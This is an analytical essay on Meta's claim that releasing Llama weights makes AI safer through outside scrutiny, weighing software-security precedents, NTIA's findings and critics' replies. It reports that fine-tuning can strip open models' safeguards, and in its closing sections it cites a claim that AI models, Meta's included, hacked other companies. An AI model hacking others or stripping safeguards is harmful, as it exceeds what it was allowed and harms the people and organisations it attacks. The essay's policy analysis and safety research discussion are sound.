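# Meta's argument that open weights make AI safer through outside scrutiny

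## What did Meta claim in 2024?

Since 2023, Meta has let the public download many of its AI models, especially the Llama family of language models. In 2024 the company argued that this makes AI safer because anyone who downloads a model can test it, so people outside the company will find faults that its own staff would have missed. Meta made this argument in March 2024 in comments to a US government inquiry, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, repeated it in a public letter that July. Critics reply that people who mean to do harm can download the models too, and that testing does not stop them.

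### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights. During training, a program adjusts them until the model's output comes close to what its developer wants. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency in the US Department of Commerce that ran the inquiry, wrote in its launch notice that someone who has the weights does not need to train a model from scratch and can more easily adapt it to other goals (NTIA, 2024). NTIA added that this opens up new uses but may also remove safeguards, which are the training or added filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. The usual way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data to change its behaviour.

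An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever else the developer withholds. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer, and other people can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. This lets the developer monitor what people ask of the model, cut off a customer who abuses it and change the model at any time. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on a private machine, where the developer can't see how it is used.

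In its comments, Meta granted that offering a model as a service gives the developer several ways to check outputs and vet users. But it argued that releasing the weights brings a more valuable benefit, outside scrutiny, which is examination of the model by people who do not work for its developer. Much of this scrutiny is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully to find its faults.

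### Why critics dispute the name "open source"

Meta has usually called its open-weight models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has objected since Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of use. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the group accused Meta of confusing the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

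Fortune (2023) reported that the Llama 2 licence required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release to ask Meta for a separate licence, and barred everyone from using Llama 2 to improve other large language models. That licence was still current when Meta filed its comments. Meta kept the 700-million threshold for Llama 3.1, which was released alongside Zuckerberg's letter, and again in its *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*.

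Users must also accept a policy that forbids, among other things, breaking the law, planning activities that risk death or injury, and intentionally deceiving people. Meta presented these bans as part of releasing models responsibly. The Open Source Initiative says they are a reason not to call the models open source, a term it reserves for software that anyone can use for any purpose. The organisation repeated this objection for the Llama 3 models in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, and added that newer versions of the licence exclude people in the European Union.

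Meta does not publish its training data with the weights. The company cited privacy, saying that someone might use the data to extract personal information from the model. It also pointed out that developers can fine-tune a model without the original data. The Open Source Initiative requires more in its definition of open source AI, which it issued in October 2024, after both of Meta's documents. A developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, criticized that standard in *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, telling ITPro that it was a "one size fits all" approach to something better described as a spectrum. Meta had made a similar argument in March, when it told NTIA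 that openness in AI comes in degrees and that the term had no settled definition.

Most of this dispute is about law and naming, but the missing training data also matters for safety. Outsiders with the weights can test what a model does and study its inner workings, but they cannot check what it was trained on. Someone inspecting an open-source program can read all of its source code, so Llama's release permits narrower scrutiny than the term "open source" suggests.

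Meta's usage has since become more varied. Davison reported in *Meta launches open AI model* (2026) that the company had released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Two months later, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta called a much larger model "open-weight" and attached its own licence with limited commercial terms.

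### The NTIA inquiry

The inquiry began with President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA, to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights and then report to the president. A foundation model is one that people can fine-tune and use for many purposes. Under the order, such a model was dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

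NTIA opened the consultation on 21 February 2024. Its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), set out nine questions, most with several parts. The agency asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed ones, and how releasing weights might improve the safety and trustworthiness of AI. It also asked whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread, which parts of a model red-teamers need, and in what ways the experience of open-source software does and does not carry over to model weights. Meta did not answer this last question separately, but it compared open weights with open-source software throughout its comments.

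NTIA received 332 written comments. Meta's arrived on 27 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024). That was the last day of the 30-day comment window.

### The argument in Meta's comments

A good part of Meta's 48-page comments to NTIA concerns American competitiveness. When NTIA asked which risks of open weights were the most severe, Meta answered that it would be for the United States to restrict their release while other countries kept releasing them. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, stressed the same point to Bloomberg Law, saying that others would fill the vacuum.

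The argument from scrutiny appears in pieces, in the introduction and in the answers on risks, benefits and security. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Releasing a model's weights lets a wide community test the model, including regulators, AI experts and hobbyists.
2. These outsiders find faults that the developer's own staff miss.
3. The developer and the community then fix the faults, in later models or in the tools around them.
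4. Closed models lack this continuous scrutiny and depend on in-house experts, so their faults can stay hidden, and open to attack, for longer.
5. Therefore responsible release makes AI models safer, in general, than keeping them closed.

Meta sometimes stated the conclusion more weakly. In one place it wrote only that closed models are not inherently safer and that open releases "can have safety advantages". Elsewhere it called open models "a safer option" in general. The stronger claim needs all four premises, but the weaker one needs very little support. If thieves can steal closed weights and comparable open models exist anyway, then secrecy does not guarantee safety, whether or not outside testers find or fix anything.

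The claim that closed models rely on in-house experts is overstated, as Meta's own comments show. In 2023, Meta submitted Llama 2 to a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others also submitted models, and more than 2,500 hackers took part. Several of these companies kept their leading models closed, but outsiders still tested them. Answering a later question, Meta acknowledged that testers can attack a model with only an ordinary user's access.

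Meta wrote that researchers who have the weights can carry out a "deeper and more reliable analysis". They may be able to tell, for example, whether a model has stored sensitive information. They can also imitate a hostile state, which is more likely than an ordinary user to have obtained the weights. This seems a sounder basis for the argument than the contrast between a model that many people examine and one that nobody does. The advantage of release then depends on how many important faults only someone with the weights can find, or find soon enough, and Meta did not estimate that number.

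Meta also appealed to incentives to support its claim that outsiders find more faults. It argued that a bad actor who discovers a fault through a closed model's service is unlikely to report it, which leaves all the detection to the model's owner. This is true, but a bad actor who discovers a fault in downloaded weights has no more reason to report it. The argument therefore supports Meta's claim only if releasing the weights attracts enough well-meaning testers to find faults faster than bad actors do.

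Meta reported that since releasing Llama 2 it had tracked dozens of improvements, feature requests and bugs raised by developers, and that these had led to changes in its next models and safety tools. It conceded in the same answer that a developer cannot patch an open model the way it would patch ordinary software.

Meta also made two arguments besides the one from scrutiny. First, it warned that closed models create an "illusion of security", since their weights can leak. After a leak, only the developer would know enough to limit the damage, because nobody else would have had the chance to study the model. Second, Meta asked NTIA to judge release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing weights adds to what existing technology and closed models already allow. Its example was phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to extract passwords or money. Criminals wrote such emails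 long before language models existed, and the harm comes only when someone acts on the message, so Meta thought it wiser to strengthen defences at that stage than to restrict access to models. This second argument does not depend on whether outsiders examine Llama models.

### The conditions Meta attached

In its comments, Meta wrote that its strategy of openness "is not absolute", that it decides case by case, and that not every model should be released. It named two that it had held back. For Audiobox, a model that generates speech and other sound, the company published a demonstration and a research paper but gave only a small group of researchers access to the model, because people could use such a tool to impersonate someone's voice. The other was a model that reconstructs images from brain activity.

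Meta described a staged approach as an option between full release and none. It had given the original Llama to researchers first and acted on their feedback before moving to a licence that allowed commercial use. It added that release might not always make business sense, given the cost of training.

Meta said that assessment comes before release because it knew of no technical way to regain control of released weights that a determined and capable actor could not overcome. For Llama 2, it described red-teaming by more than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside vendors, with expertise in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. They tested whether the model would help with criminal planning, human trafficking and privacy violations, among other things, and Meta ran separate tests on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Testing by the wider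 community follows release and mainly helps improve the next model and the surrounding tools.

These conditions make the position more reasonable but also narrower. In March 2024, Meta defended only the release of models that had already passed its own checks, so how much safety outsiders add depends on how much those checks miss. With Audiobox, Meta was worried about misuse, so it combined outside scrutiny with restricted access. So the company did not think that every model needs public release to get useful outside testing, or that the benefits of scrutiny always outweigh the danger of abuse.

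### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was its largest open-weight model up to then. Zuckerberg published a letter with it, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Much of the letter makes the commercial case to developers, explaining why they and Meta would gain from open models. It opens with the history of Linux, the free operating system that overtook the closed versions of Unix sold by large companies. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop in a similar way.

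Zuckerberg divided harm from AI into two kinds. Unintentional harm is harm that an AI system causes without the people running it intending it, such as when a model gives bad health advice. He also gave more distant examples, such as models that copy themselves or pursue a goal so single-mindedly that humanity suffers. Intentional harm occurs when a bad actor uses a model to cause damage.

Zuckerberg based his argument about scrutiny on unintentional harm. He wrote that open models should be significantly safer in this respect because they are more transparent and many people can examine them, and that open-source software had historically been more secure for the same reason. He also said that unintentional harm covers most of the concerns people have about AI, including most of the catastrophic scenarios. This claim strengthens his case by making the harms that scrutiny helps prevent look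 like most of the problem, but he gave no survey or count to support it. Even if he is right about the number of concerns, they may differ in likelihood and severity, and a few kinds of deliberate misuse could outweigh many kinds of accident.

For intentional harm he gave other reasons, none of which depends on outsiders finding faults in a model. He said Meta tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release, and noted in passing that anyone else can test them too. He argued that because the models learn from information already on the internet, they should be compared with what a person could quickly find through a search engine. If individuals become able to use AI to devise new kinds of harm, he expected governments and large institutions to restrain them, because these would have models of a similar generation and far more computing power to run them on. He thought secrecy would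 not stop hostile states, because their spies could steal the weights anyway, and that closing American models would mainly deprive universities, start-ups and small businesses.

The March comments make no such division by intent. They refer to "vulnerabilities" in general, a word borrowed from computer security, where a flaw matters largely because an attacker may exploit it. If Meta meant it in that sense, it expected scrutiny to help against some deliberate attacks as well as accidents. By July Zuckerberg had given scrutiny a narrower role and stated its result with more confidence. He wrote that open source AI would be safer than the alternatives, and left out the comments' references to a spectrum and to case-by-case decisions, as well as their admission that Meta cannot patch or recall a released model. The balance between large and small actors, which the comments hardly mention, became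 his main answer to misuse by individuals. It has since moved to the centre of his thinking, and in August 2026 his *The Future is for Everyone* called "balance of power" the foundation of safety.

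## Does outside scrutiny make a released model safer, as it does software?

Zuckerberg's claim about scrutiny depends on a comparison with open-source software, which works fairly well for finding faults and badly for repairing them. In software, scrutiny improves security through a chain of steps:

1. Outsiders can look at the program.
2. One of them finds a fault.
3. The finder reports it to the developer.
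4. The developer, or somebody else, repairs it.
5. The repair reaches the copies that people are using.

If any step fails, people go on running the faulty version, no matter how many outsiders have examined it.

### How weights differ from code

Programmers write source code in a form that other people can read, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the think tank Center for a New American Security, argued that this reduces the practical benefit of having the weights. It also isn't clear what a model's source code would be. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI's responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024) left open whether the training data, the weights or other parts should count as the source, separately or together.

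Meta withholds Llama's training data, so an outsider who sees the model misbehave cannot check whether the data caused it. In *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) told NTIA that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks, but conceded that publishing weights alone does not provide enough transparency. Withers saw a benefit in open weights because people who have them can study how a model's inner workings shape its behaviour. He added that the largest models won't run on consumer hardware, which means fewer people can examine them than can download them.

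A fault in code usually sits in particular lines, and a reader can explain why those lines are wrong. A model's behaviour comes from a huge number of weights acting together, and Withers considered it impractical to isolate a specific bug in them, let alone prove that a model will behave reliably in the real world. It is useful for a red-teamer to show that a certain prompt produces a harmful answer, but the developer can't learn from that example what caused the failure or how many other prompts would have the same effect.

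Reporting flaws is the part of software scrutiny that carries over most easily to AI models. Trivedi and Meysenburg described an established system in which security researchers report their findings, developers get an alert and someone writes a patch. Meta has copied parts of this system for Llama. It accepts reports through GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and through separate channels for software bugs and violations of its use policy.

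Flaws are much harder to repair in a model than in software. Meta itself told NTIA that developers can apply a code fix universally, while changes to the data or weights often need tailoring or require retraining the model. Withers went further, saying that even when researchers broadly understand a weakness, removing it robustly is generally not straightforward. Openness still helps a little, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune an improved version, much as outsiders can patch a program its developers have abandoned.

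The comparison is weakest at the last step. Meta conceded that it cannot patch or recall downloaded copies. Software developers can't force everyone to update either, but the operator of a vulnerable web server wants the patch because an attack would harm them. Someone who wants to exploit a model's fault has a reason to keep the old copy. With a closed model, the developer changes the service once and every user gets the change.

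Meta answers that outside findings improve its next model and the separate tools around the current one, a collection it calls Purple Llama. One of these tools, Llama Guard, is a classifier that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks certain kinds of harmful content. Another, CyberSecEval, is a set of cybersecurity risk tests that Meta ran on a programming model before releasing it. Meta said it can quickly deploy such tools for developers to build into their systems.

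This is a reasonable answer for accidental harm. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot on Llama can install a better filter without waiting for a new model, and it will usually want to. But each developer has to choose to install the filter, and the fault stays in the model's weights. So scrutiny can make later models and well-maintained products safer, but it doesn't change the released model.

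### The four security flaws Meta cited

Meta was only partly right when it told NTIA that the open-source community had identified and addressed four famous security flaws: Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown. It cited them to show what a wide community can do.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that many websites use to encrypt traffic. *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014) recounts that a German graduate student working as an unpaid volunteer introduced the flaw in 2011 and a British consultant approved the code. The faulty version came out in March 2012. Thousands of large companies used it, but according to Schneier none of them took the time to review the code. Neel Mehta of Google's security team first reported the flaw on 1 April 2014, two years after its release, and researchers at the security company Codenomicon found it independently two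 days later.

Mehta said he had been going through the code "line by line", according to *The Fuzzing Files* by the security company ForAllSecure. Nobody can read a model's weights that way. ForAllSecure also connected the near-simultaneous discoveries with fuzz testing, in which a tool feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to see what breaks. Fuzz testing is closer than reading code to what red-teamers do with a model. OpenSSL's developers released a corrected version on 7 April, but a scan that June found 309,197 public web servers still vulnerable, and more than 91,000 devices remained vulnerable in July 2019.

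Shellshock, a flaw in bash, an open-source program that runs typed commands on Linux and similar systems, went unnoticed for far longer. Wheeler (2014), in *Shellshock*, traced it to a change that bash's lead developer made in August 1989. Stéphane Chazelas, an outsider, reported it 25 years later, in September 2014. Wheeler quoted the security researcher Michal Zalewski, who said most people would not have thought auditing bash was worth their time.

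Open code helped much more with the repair. The lead developer's first fix, published on 24 September, failed, as other researchers showed the same day. Florian Weimer of the software company Red Hat quickly posted a more general fix. Several Linux distributors adopted his approach without waiting for the lead developer, who accepted it into the official version on 27 September. An outsider could publish a retrained copy of Llama, but not a short patch that other people could check by reading it. Even with bash, attackers had already used the flaw to take over machines, and Wheeler warned that many devices had no reasonable way to receive an update.

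Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in processors, not in open-source software. According to *Meltdown and Spectre*, the website of the researchers who found them, Meltdown potentially affected nearly every Intel processor made since 1995, and Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and ARM. *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* (Davies, 2018) reported that Jann Horn of Google came across them after reading Intel's processor manuals, which run to thousands of pages. Horn (2018) wrote that Google told the three companies about the flaws on 1 June 2017.

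Others found the flaws independently. *Spectre and Meltdown*, by Horn, Kocher and colleagues, credits the security company Cyberus Technology and Graz University of Technology with finding Meltdown, and Paul Kocher, working with several academics and an engineer at the technology company Rambus, with finding Spectre. Open-source programmers helped with the repair, since Linux received a patch against Meltdown, but Windows and Apple's closed operating system received patches too.

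Meta's examples therefore include two flaws in open-source code, which outsiders missed for two years and 25 years, and two in closed hardware that outsiders found anyway. They show that allowing people to inspect a product doesn't guarantee that anyone will. They can't settle whether open or closed products have more undiscovered faults, because four cases chosen for their fame can't be used to estimate rates. The chip flaws do support Meta's argument in one respect, because anyone who buys a processor can experiment on it privately for as long as they like, which is closer to having a model's weights than to using a company's online service.

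### What outsiders found in Meta's own models

Meta also gave NTIA evidence about AI models, most clearly the case of BlenderBot 2, an early Meta chatbot. Researchers found ways to trick it into remembering misinformation, and Meta said their work made its successor, BlenderBot 3, more resistant. The example covers most of the steps from outside scrutiny to a safer model, but Meta did not report how much more resistant BlenderBot 3 was or whether the researchers had needed the weights. A tester might well have exposed the fault just by talking to the chatbot.

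The evidence on Llama 2 is broader but vaguer. Meta did not say how many of the dozens of reports it tracked concerned safety, or link any of them to a specific fix. Some of this feedback probably made Llama safer, but Meta's account does not show by how much, or whether a closed developer would have received similar complaints from its customers.

Meta's third example is watermarking research at the University of Maryland, where it said its 2022 release of a language model called OPT had enabled advances. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's text that lets a detector recognise the text as machine-made. Researchers create one by changing how the model chooses its words, which they can do freely with the weights but usually not through a company's service. Openness probably did matter here, but it led to a possible safeguard for many models rather than a repair to OPT. Anyone running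 an open-weight model can also leave the watermark out.

The 2023 red-teaming event at DEF CON supports Meta's case least. Meta told NTIA that the hackers had analysed and stress-tested the models, but didn't say what they found or what any company fixed. The event also didn't depend on released weights, since some of the models were closed. Meta itself wrote that when many red-teamers play the part of typical users, the testing environment should be easy to use, so that they don't waste time learning how to work with weights.

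Researchers have also published many attacks on the safeguards of both open and closed models, and Withers noted that access to weights appears to help them find particularly strong attacks. Meta cited one such study, of Llama 2 and closed models, and said it was taking note of the findings for its future benchmark work, but the findings had not led to a fix, at least at the time.

Together, Meta's examples make it plausible that outsiders improved its later models, but they provide little evidence that the improvement depended on publishing the weights. The accounts also all come from Meta, which had an interest in persuading NTIA not to recommend restrictions.

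### Research that needed the inside of a model

Better evidence for access to weights comes from research on how models store what they know, which researchers could not do by typing prompts into a chatbot. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) draws on several such studies. One, by Jain and colleagues (2023), found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top, which makes a capability seem gone when it is still there. Che and colleagues (2025) compared methods for making safeguards hard to remove and got the best results from circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a network's internal activity when the network processes harmful material.

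These findings matter for Meta's argument because they concern the repair step. If a developer responds to a fault by fine-tuning the model, the model may pass the next round of tests with the dangerous knowledge still inside it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that others could consistently undo existing safeguards of this type within several hundred steps of further training, or fewer. (In each step, a program adjusts the weights slightly.)

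Researchers from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the University of Oxford tried to solve this by keeping the knowledge out of the models from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents on biology that could have dangerous uses. The stricter filter dropped every document that matched a list of keywords, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. For the last phase, a milder filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and restored those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

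The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times better than the earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This result has limits. The team measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, and no defence the team tested held up against every attack. The models were also weak. The team trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of the four-choice questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 405B is almost 60 times as large. It is unclear whether the filter would work as well at that size.

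*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that outside researchers can discover how to build safer open-weight models, but weaker evidence for Meta's way of releasing them. The experiment required control over the training data and enough computing power to train new models, and downloading Llama gives a researcher neither. The team used Llama 3.3 to draw up its list of keywords, but a closed model could probably have done that too. EleutherAI and its partners published their data and code along with the weights, so other researchers can study how removing particular documents affects a model, which they can't do with Llama. Any developer can now apply the method to its next model, open or closed, but that won't make the models people have already downloaded any safer.

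### Outside testing without public release

A developer can also get outside scrutiny while keeping its weights private. It can pay outsiders who report faults (a bug bounty), give selected researchers deeper access, or let a government institute test a model before launch.

Intel's experience with Meltdown suggests what a bounty can achieve for a closed product. Intel paid researchers who had reported the flaw, and they thanked the company for handling it professionally. But the manufacturers controlled much of the repair, and seven months passed between Horn's report and the public announcement. According to Davies, Horn told a conference that he had no contact with Intel for months after reporting the flaws, though a Google spokesman said that his team and Intel had been in touch regularly. With bash, the official version of the general fix came only 15 days after Chazelas's report, partly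 because outsiders could write it. The comparison is rough, since a processor flaw is much harder to fix. A closed AI model also has an advantage over both products, because its developer can update every user at once.

Selected researchers can do more than bounty hunters if the developer lets them see the model's internals. Meta did something similar when it gave the first Llama to researchers before releasing later versions widely. In its comments, Meta quoted Elizabeth Seger, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that safety research is often limited by a lack of access to cutting-edge models and a lack of information about their architecture and training. Researchers can learn a model's architecture from published weights, but not how its developer trained it. These limits are a good reason to give researchers more access, but developers can do that without making the weights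 public.

The same is true of Meta's point that testers need the weights to imitate a hostile state. A government institute could examine the weights on secure computers without the developer having to publish anything. That would provide much of the technical benefit Meta described, at least for faults that a small expert team is likely to look for.

Testing by invitation does have drawbacks. The developer decides who gets access and may restrict what they publish. It can also change a closed model between tests, so other researchers can't repeat the result. A downloaded copy stays the same, and the developer can't take it away from a critic.

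Invited testers may also never look in the right place. Chazelas discovered Shellshock while thinking about an earlier flaw he had reported in different software, and few people would have thought to commission an audit of bash. Public weights allow that sort of discovery. But if someone found a flaw in Llama this way, the fix would have to wait for Meta's next model, and the old copies would still be in use.

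## Does the argument answer deliberate misuse?

Outside scrutiny does little to stop someone who wants a model to cause harm. A researcher who finds a way to get dangerous help from Llama may report it to Meta, but a criminal will keep it secret and use it. The criminal can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy with some further training, and can keep that copy however much Meta improves the next model. This is the critics' main reply to Meta. It concerns what Zuckerberg called intentional harm, so it does not rebut his claim about accidents.

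NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the final report of the inquiry, accepted much of this reply. It noted that people can also get around closed models' safeguards, for example with cleverly worded prompts. But a company that runs its model as a service can screen what users send, and the report found that such measures don't work reliably once people have the weights.

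Meta and Zuckerberg have defended releasing model weights with three other arguments. They say that harm should be measured against what people can already do with a web search, that governments and companies with more computing power can restrain smaller actors, and that keeping weights private won't stop hostile states from stealing them.

### How to measure marginal risk

Meta based its comparison with existing technology on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). One of the paper's 25 authors, Joelle Pineau, was Meta's vice president for AI research. To establish how much open models add to a particular kind of misuse, an analyst works through six steps:

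1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies, on subjects ranging from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show, on their own, that open models had increased the danger, though Kapoor and colleagues stressed that the gaps didn't make the studies wrong.

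In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions about different harms. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because hackers already had tools for this and the team knew of no successful use of an open model. But they found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of people who had not consented. People had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular victims, amateurs could run the resulting models on a laptop or phone, and the developers' safeguards were easy to get around. So the method Meta recommended doesn't always support release. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that it can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risks against the added benefits.

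### Meta's phishing example

Meta's argument about phishing leaves out some of the six steps. Meta named the threat and correctly noted that it is old. It also listed defences that work no matter who wrote the email, such as multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. It cited research in which language models were good at detecting phishing. But Meta gave no figures for how well these defences work, or for how many more people fall for a message when a model helps to write it. Kapoor and colleagues found similar gaps on the other side of the debate, in a 2023 study by Hazell, which warned that low-skilled criminals could use language models to write personalised emails.

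If a model lets a criminal send more phishing emails, or more convincing ones, more people will probably act on them, which is when the harm occurs. NTIA thought that help with phishing and similar deception might be the most significant near-term hacking risk from open weights.

Meta's practical conclusion still seems right. Writing a plausible phishing email takes little skill, older open models can already do it, and nobody can withdraw them. Better authentication is therefore likely to help more than restricting the next release. This reasoning doesn't apply to tasks that only the newest models can do.

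### Is a web search still the right comparison?

Zuckerberg's comparison with a search engine was reasonable in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from that year which found that language models did not give significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. NTIA wrote in July that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It added that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, laboratory equipment and the expertise to use them.

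The comparison has since become much harder to defend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting lab work. A search engine can find a published protocol, but it can't work out why a particular experiment failed. Troubleshooting is part of the expertise NTIA had counted as an obstacle. AISI also cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general performance, so open models will probably gain most of these abilities within a year of closed ones.

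These results don't show that an untrained person could make a weapon with a model's help. The physical obstacles remain, and Zuckerberg relied on them in his August 2026 essay. He expected dangerous materials to be easier to control than knowledge, and wanted regulators to approve treatments faster. He also noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused significant problems with them.

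Zuckerberg wrote that AI developers should keep reducing biological risk in their models and adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. With open weights, any adjustment would affect only later models, so waiting for examples is riskier than it is with a closed model. Filtering the training data in advance, as O'Brien and colleagues did, makes more sense for a model that nobody can recall.

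### What NTIA concluded

NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for each risk, and intervene if the added risks substantially outweighed the benefits. Meta avoided the restrictions it had argued against, but the agency did not adopt its claim that open models are generally safer. NTIA thought the models were changing too fast to tell whether open weights added more risks or more benefits.

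There was little evidence of actual misuse. NTIA noted that Llama 2 may have helped attackers download employees' login credentials, but it did not estimate how much difference the model had made.

NTIA also made its test of marginal risk stricter than Meta's. A risk had to exceed those from closed models and other technology, and also those from open weights already in circulation. This makes sense for a regulator, because banning a model achieves little if people have already downloaded an equally dangerous one. But if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release will add much risk, even though the total may become large. NTIA warned against one version of this mistake, writing that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe.

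NTIA advised waiting for evidence, but it recognized that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a model is dangerous may come only after its release. To get earlier warning, it wanted the government to test leading closed models and measure the "policymaking runway", the time open models take to match a new ability in closed ones. It admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

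### Does theft make secrecy pointless?

Meta has good reason to worry about stolen weights. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that most technology companies were far from secure enough to keep China out. In its comments to NTIA, Meta cited the arrest in March 2024 of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Meta's own weights had also leaked in 2023, soon after it gave the first Llama to researchers. That leak shows how hard it is to control weights that many outsiders have, but it is weaker evidence about weights that never leave the developer's computers.

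Andrea Miotti, executive director of the AI safety group Control AI, told TIME in July 2024 that Zuckerberg had admitted hostile actors could easily steal advanced AI, but that "his solution is to just give it to them for free". This criticism is a little unfair to Zuckerberg, who argued that secrecy would shut out universities and small companies but not spies. But his argument applies only to actors who can break into a well-defended company. Most criminals can't, so keeping the weights private still denies them the model unless someone steals and publishes it. Even a state may fail, or steal a version that is already out of date.

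By 2026 Meta had a better reason to doubt that closing American models would keep capable models from China. Chinese companies were publishing some of the most capable open-weight models, which the Chinese government and anyone else could use without stealing them. This weakens the case for Meta to hold back a model that is no more dangerous than those, but it doesn't justify releasing a more dangerous one.

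### Can large actors restrain small ones?

Zuckerberg's main answer to misuse by individuals was that governments and large institutions would have similar models and more computing power. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He told TIME that the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. He added that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are much more dangerous for countries with young institutions and few resources. Zuckerberg's argument assumes that the defender is the larger actor, which is not the case when a wealthy state or a well-funded criminal group attacks a poor country.

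Miotti made a different objection, that an attacker needs to get lucky once while a defender has to get lucky every time. This is too simple for hacking. Kapoor and colleagues recognised the same imbalance in software, but pointed out that defenders use several layers of protection, so one flaw doesn't expose everything. Defenders also have better access to their own systems and can look for flaws before an attacker does.

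Miotti's point is stronger for disease. He noted that an outbreak can become deadly within days, but getting a treatment to patients may take years. More computing power might help a government design a vaccine sooner, but it would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine.

Zuckerberg's argument also doesn't establish his conclusion. A government can use closed models to restrain criminals, and it would have a greater advantage if the criminals had nothing comparable. His case for open weights therefore depends on another danger, that a few companies or governments might control the most powerful AI. That serious concern is a reason to accept some misuse, but it doesn't show that open weights reduce misuse.

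In August 2026 Zuckerberg extended the argument to superintelligence (AI beyond human ability), writing that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but that justice would be fairer if everyone had one. The comparison leaves out the judge and the court rules that make the two sides answer each other. Outside court, a hacker can choose an unprepared victim, and a terrorist can attack without waiting for a reply.

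Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, questioned whether people would control such systems at all. As Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, he pointed out that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He called for governments to facilitate a pause in advanced AI development. His objection challenges Zuckerberg's assumption that each model will serve the person using it, but it is not a reason to prefer closed models, because it applies to them too.

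Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg on one point, telling Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open-source AI is important for protecting voting systems and benefits infrastructure when AI can be used for hacking. But he did not want everyone to depend on Meta's models for this, even fully open ones.

### How well can open-weight models hack?

Kapoor and colleagues' finding of low marginal risk from automated hacking applied to the models of early 2024. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot, published the weights.

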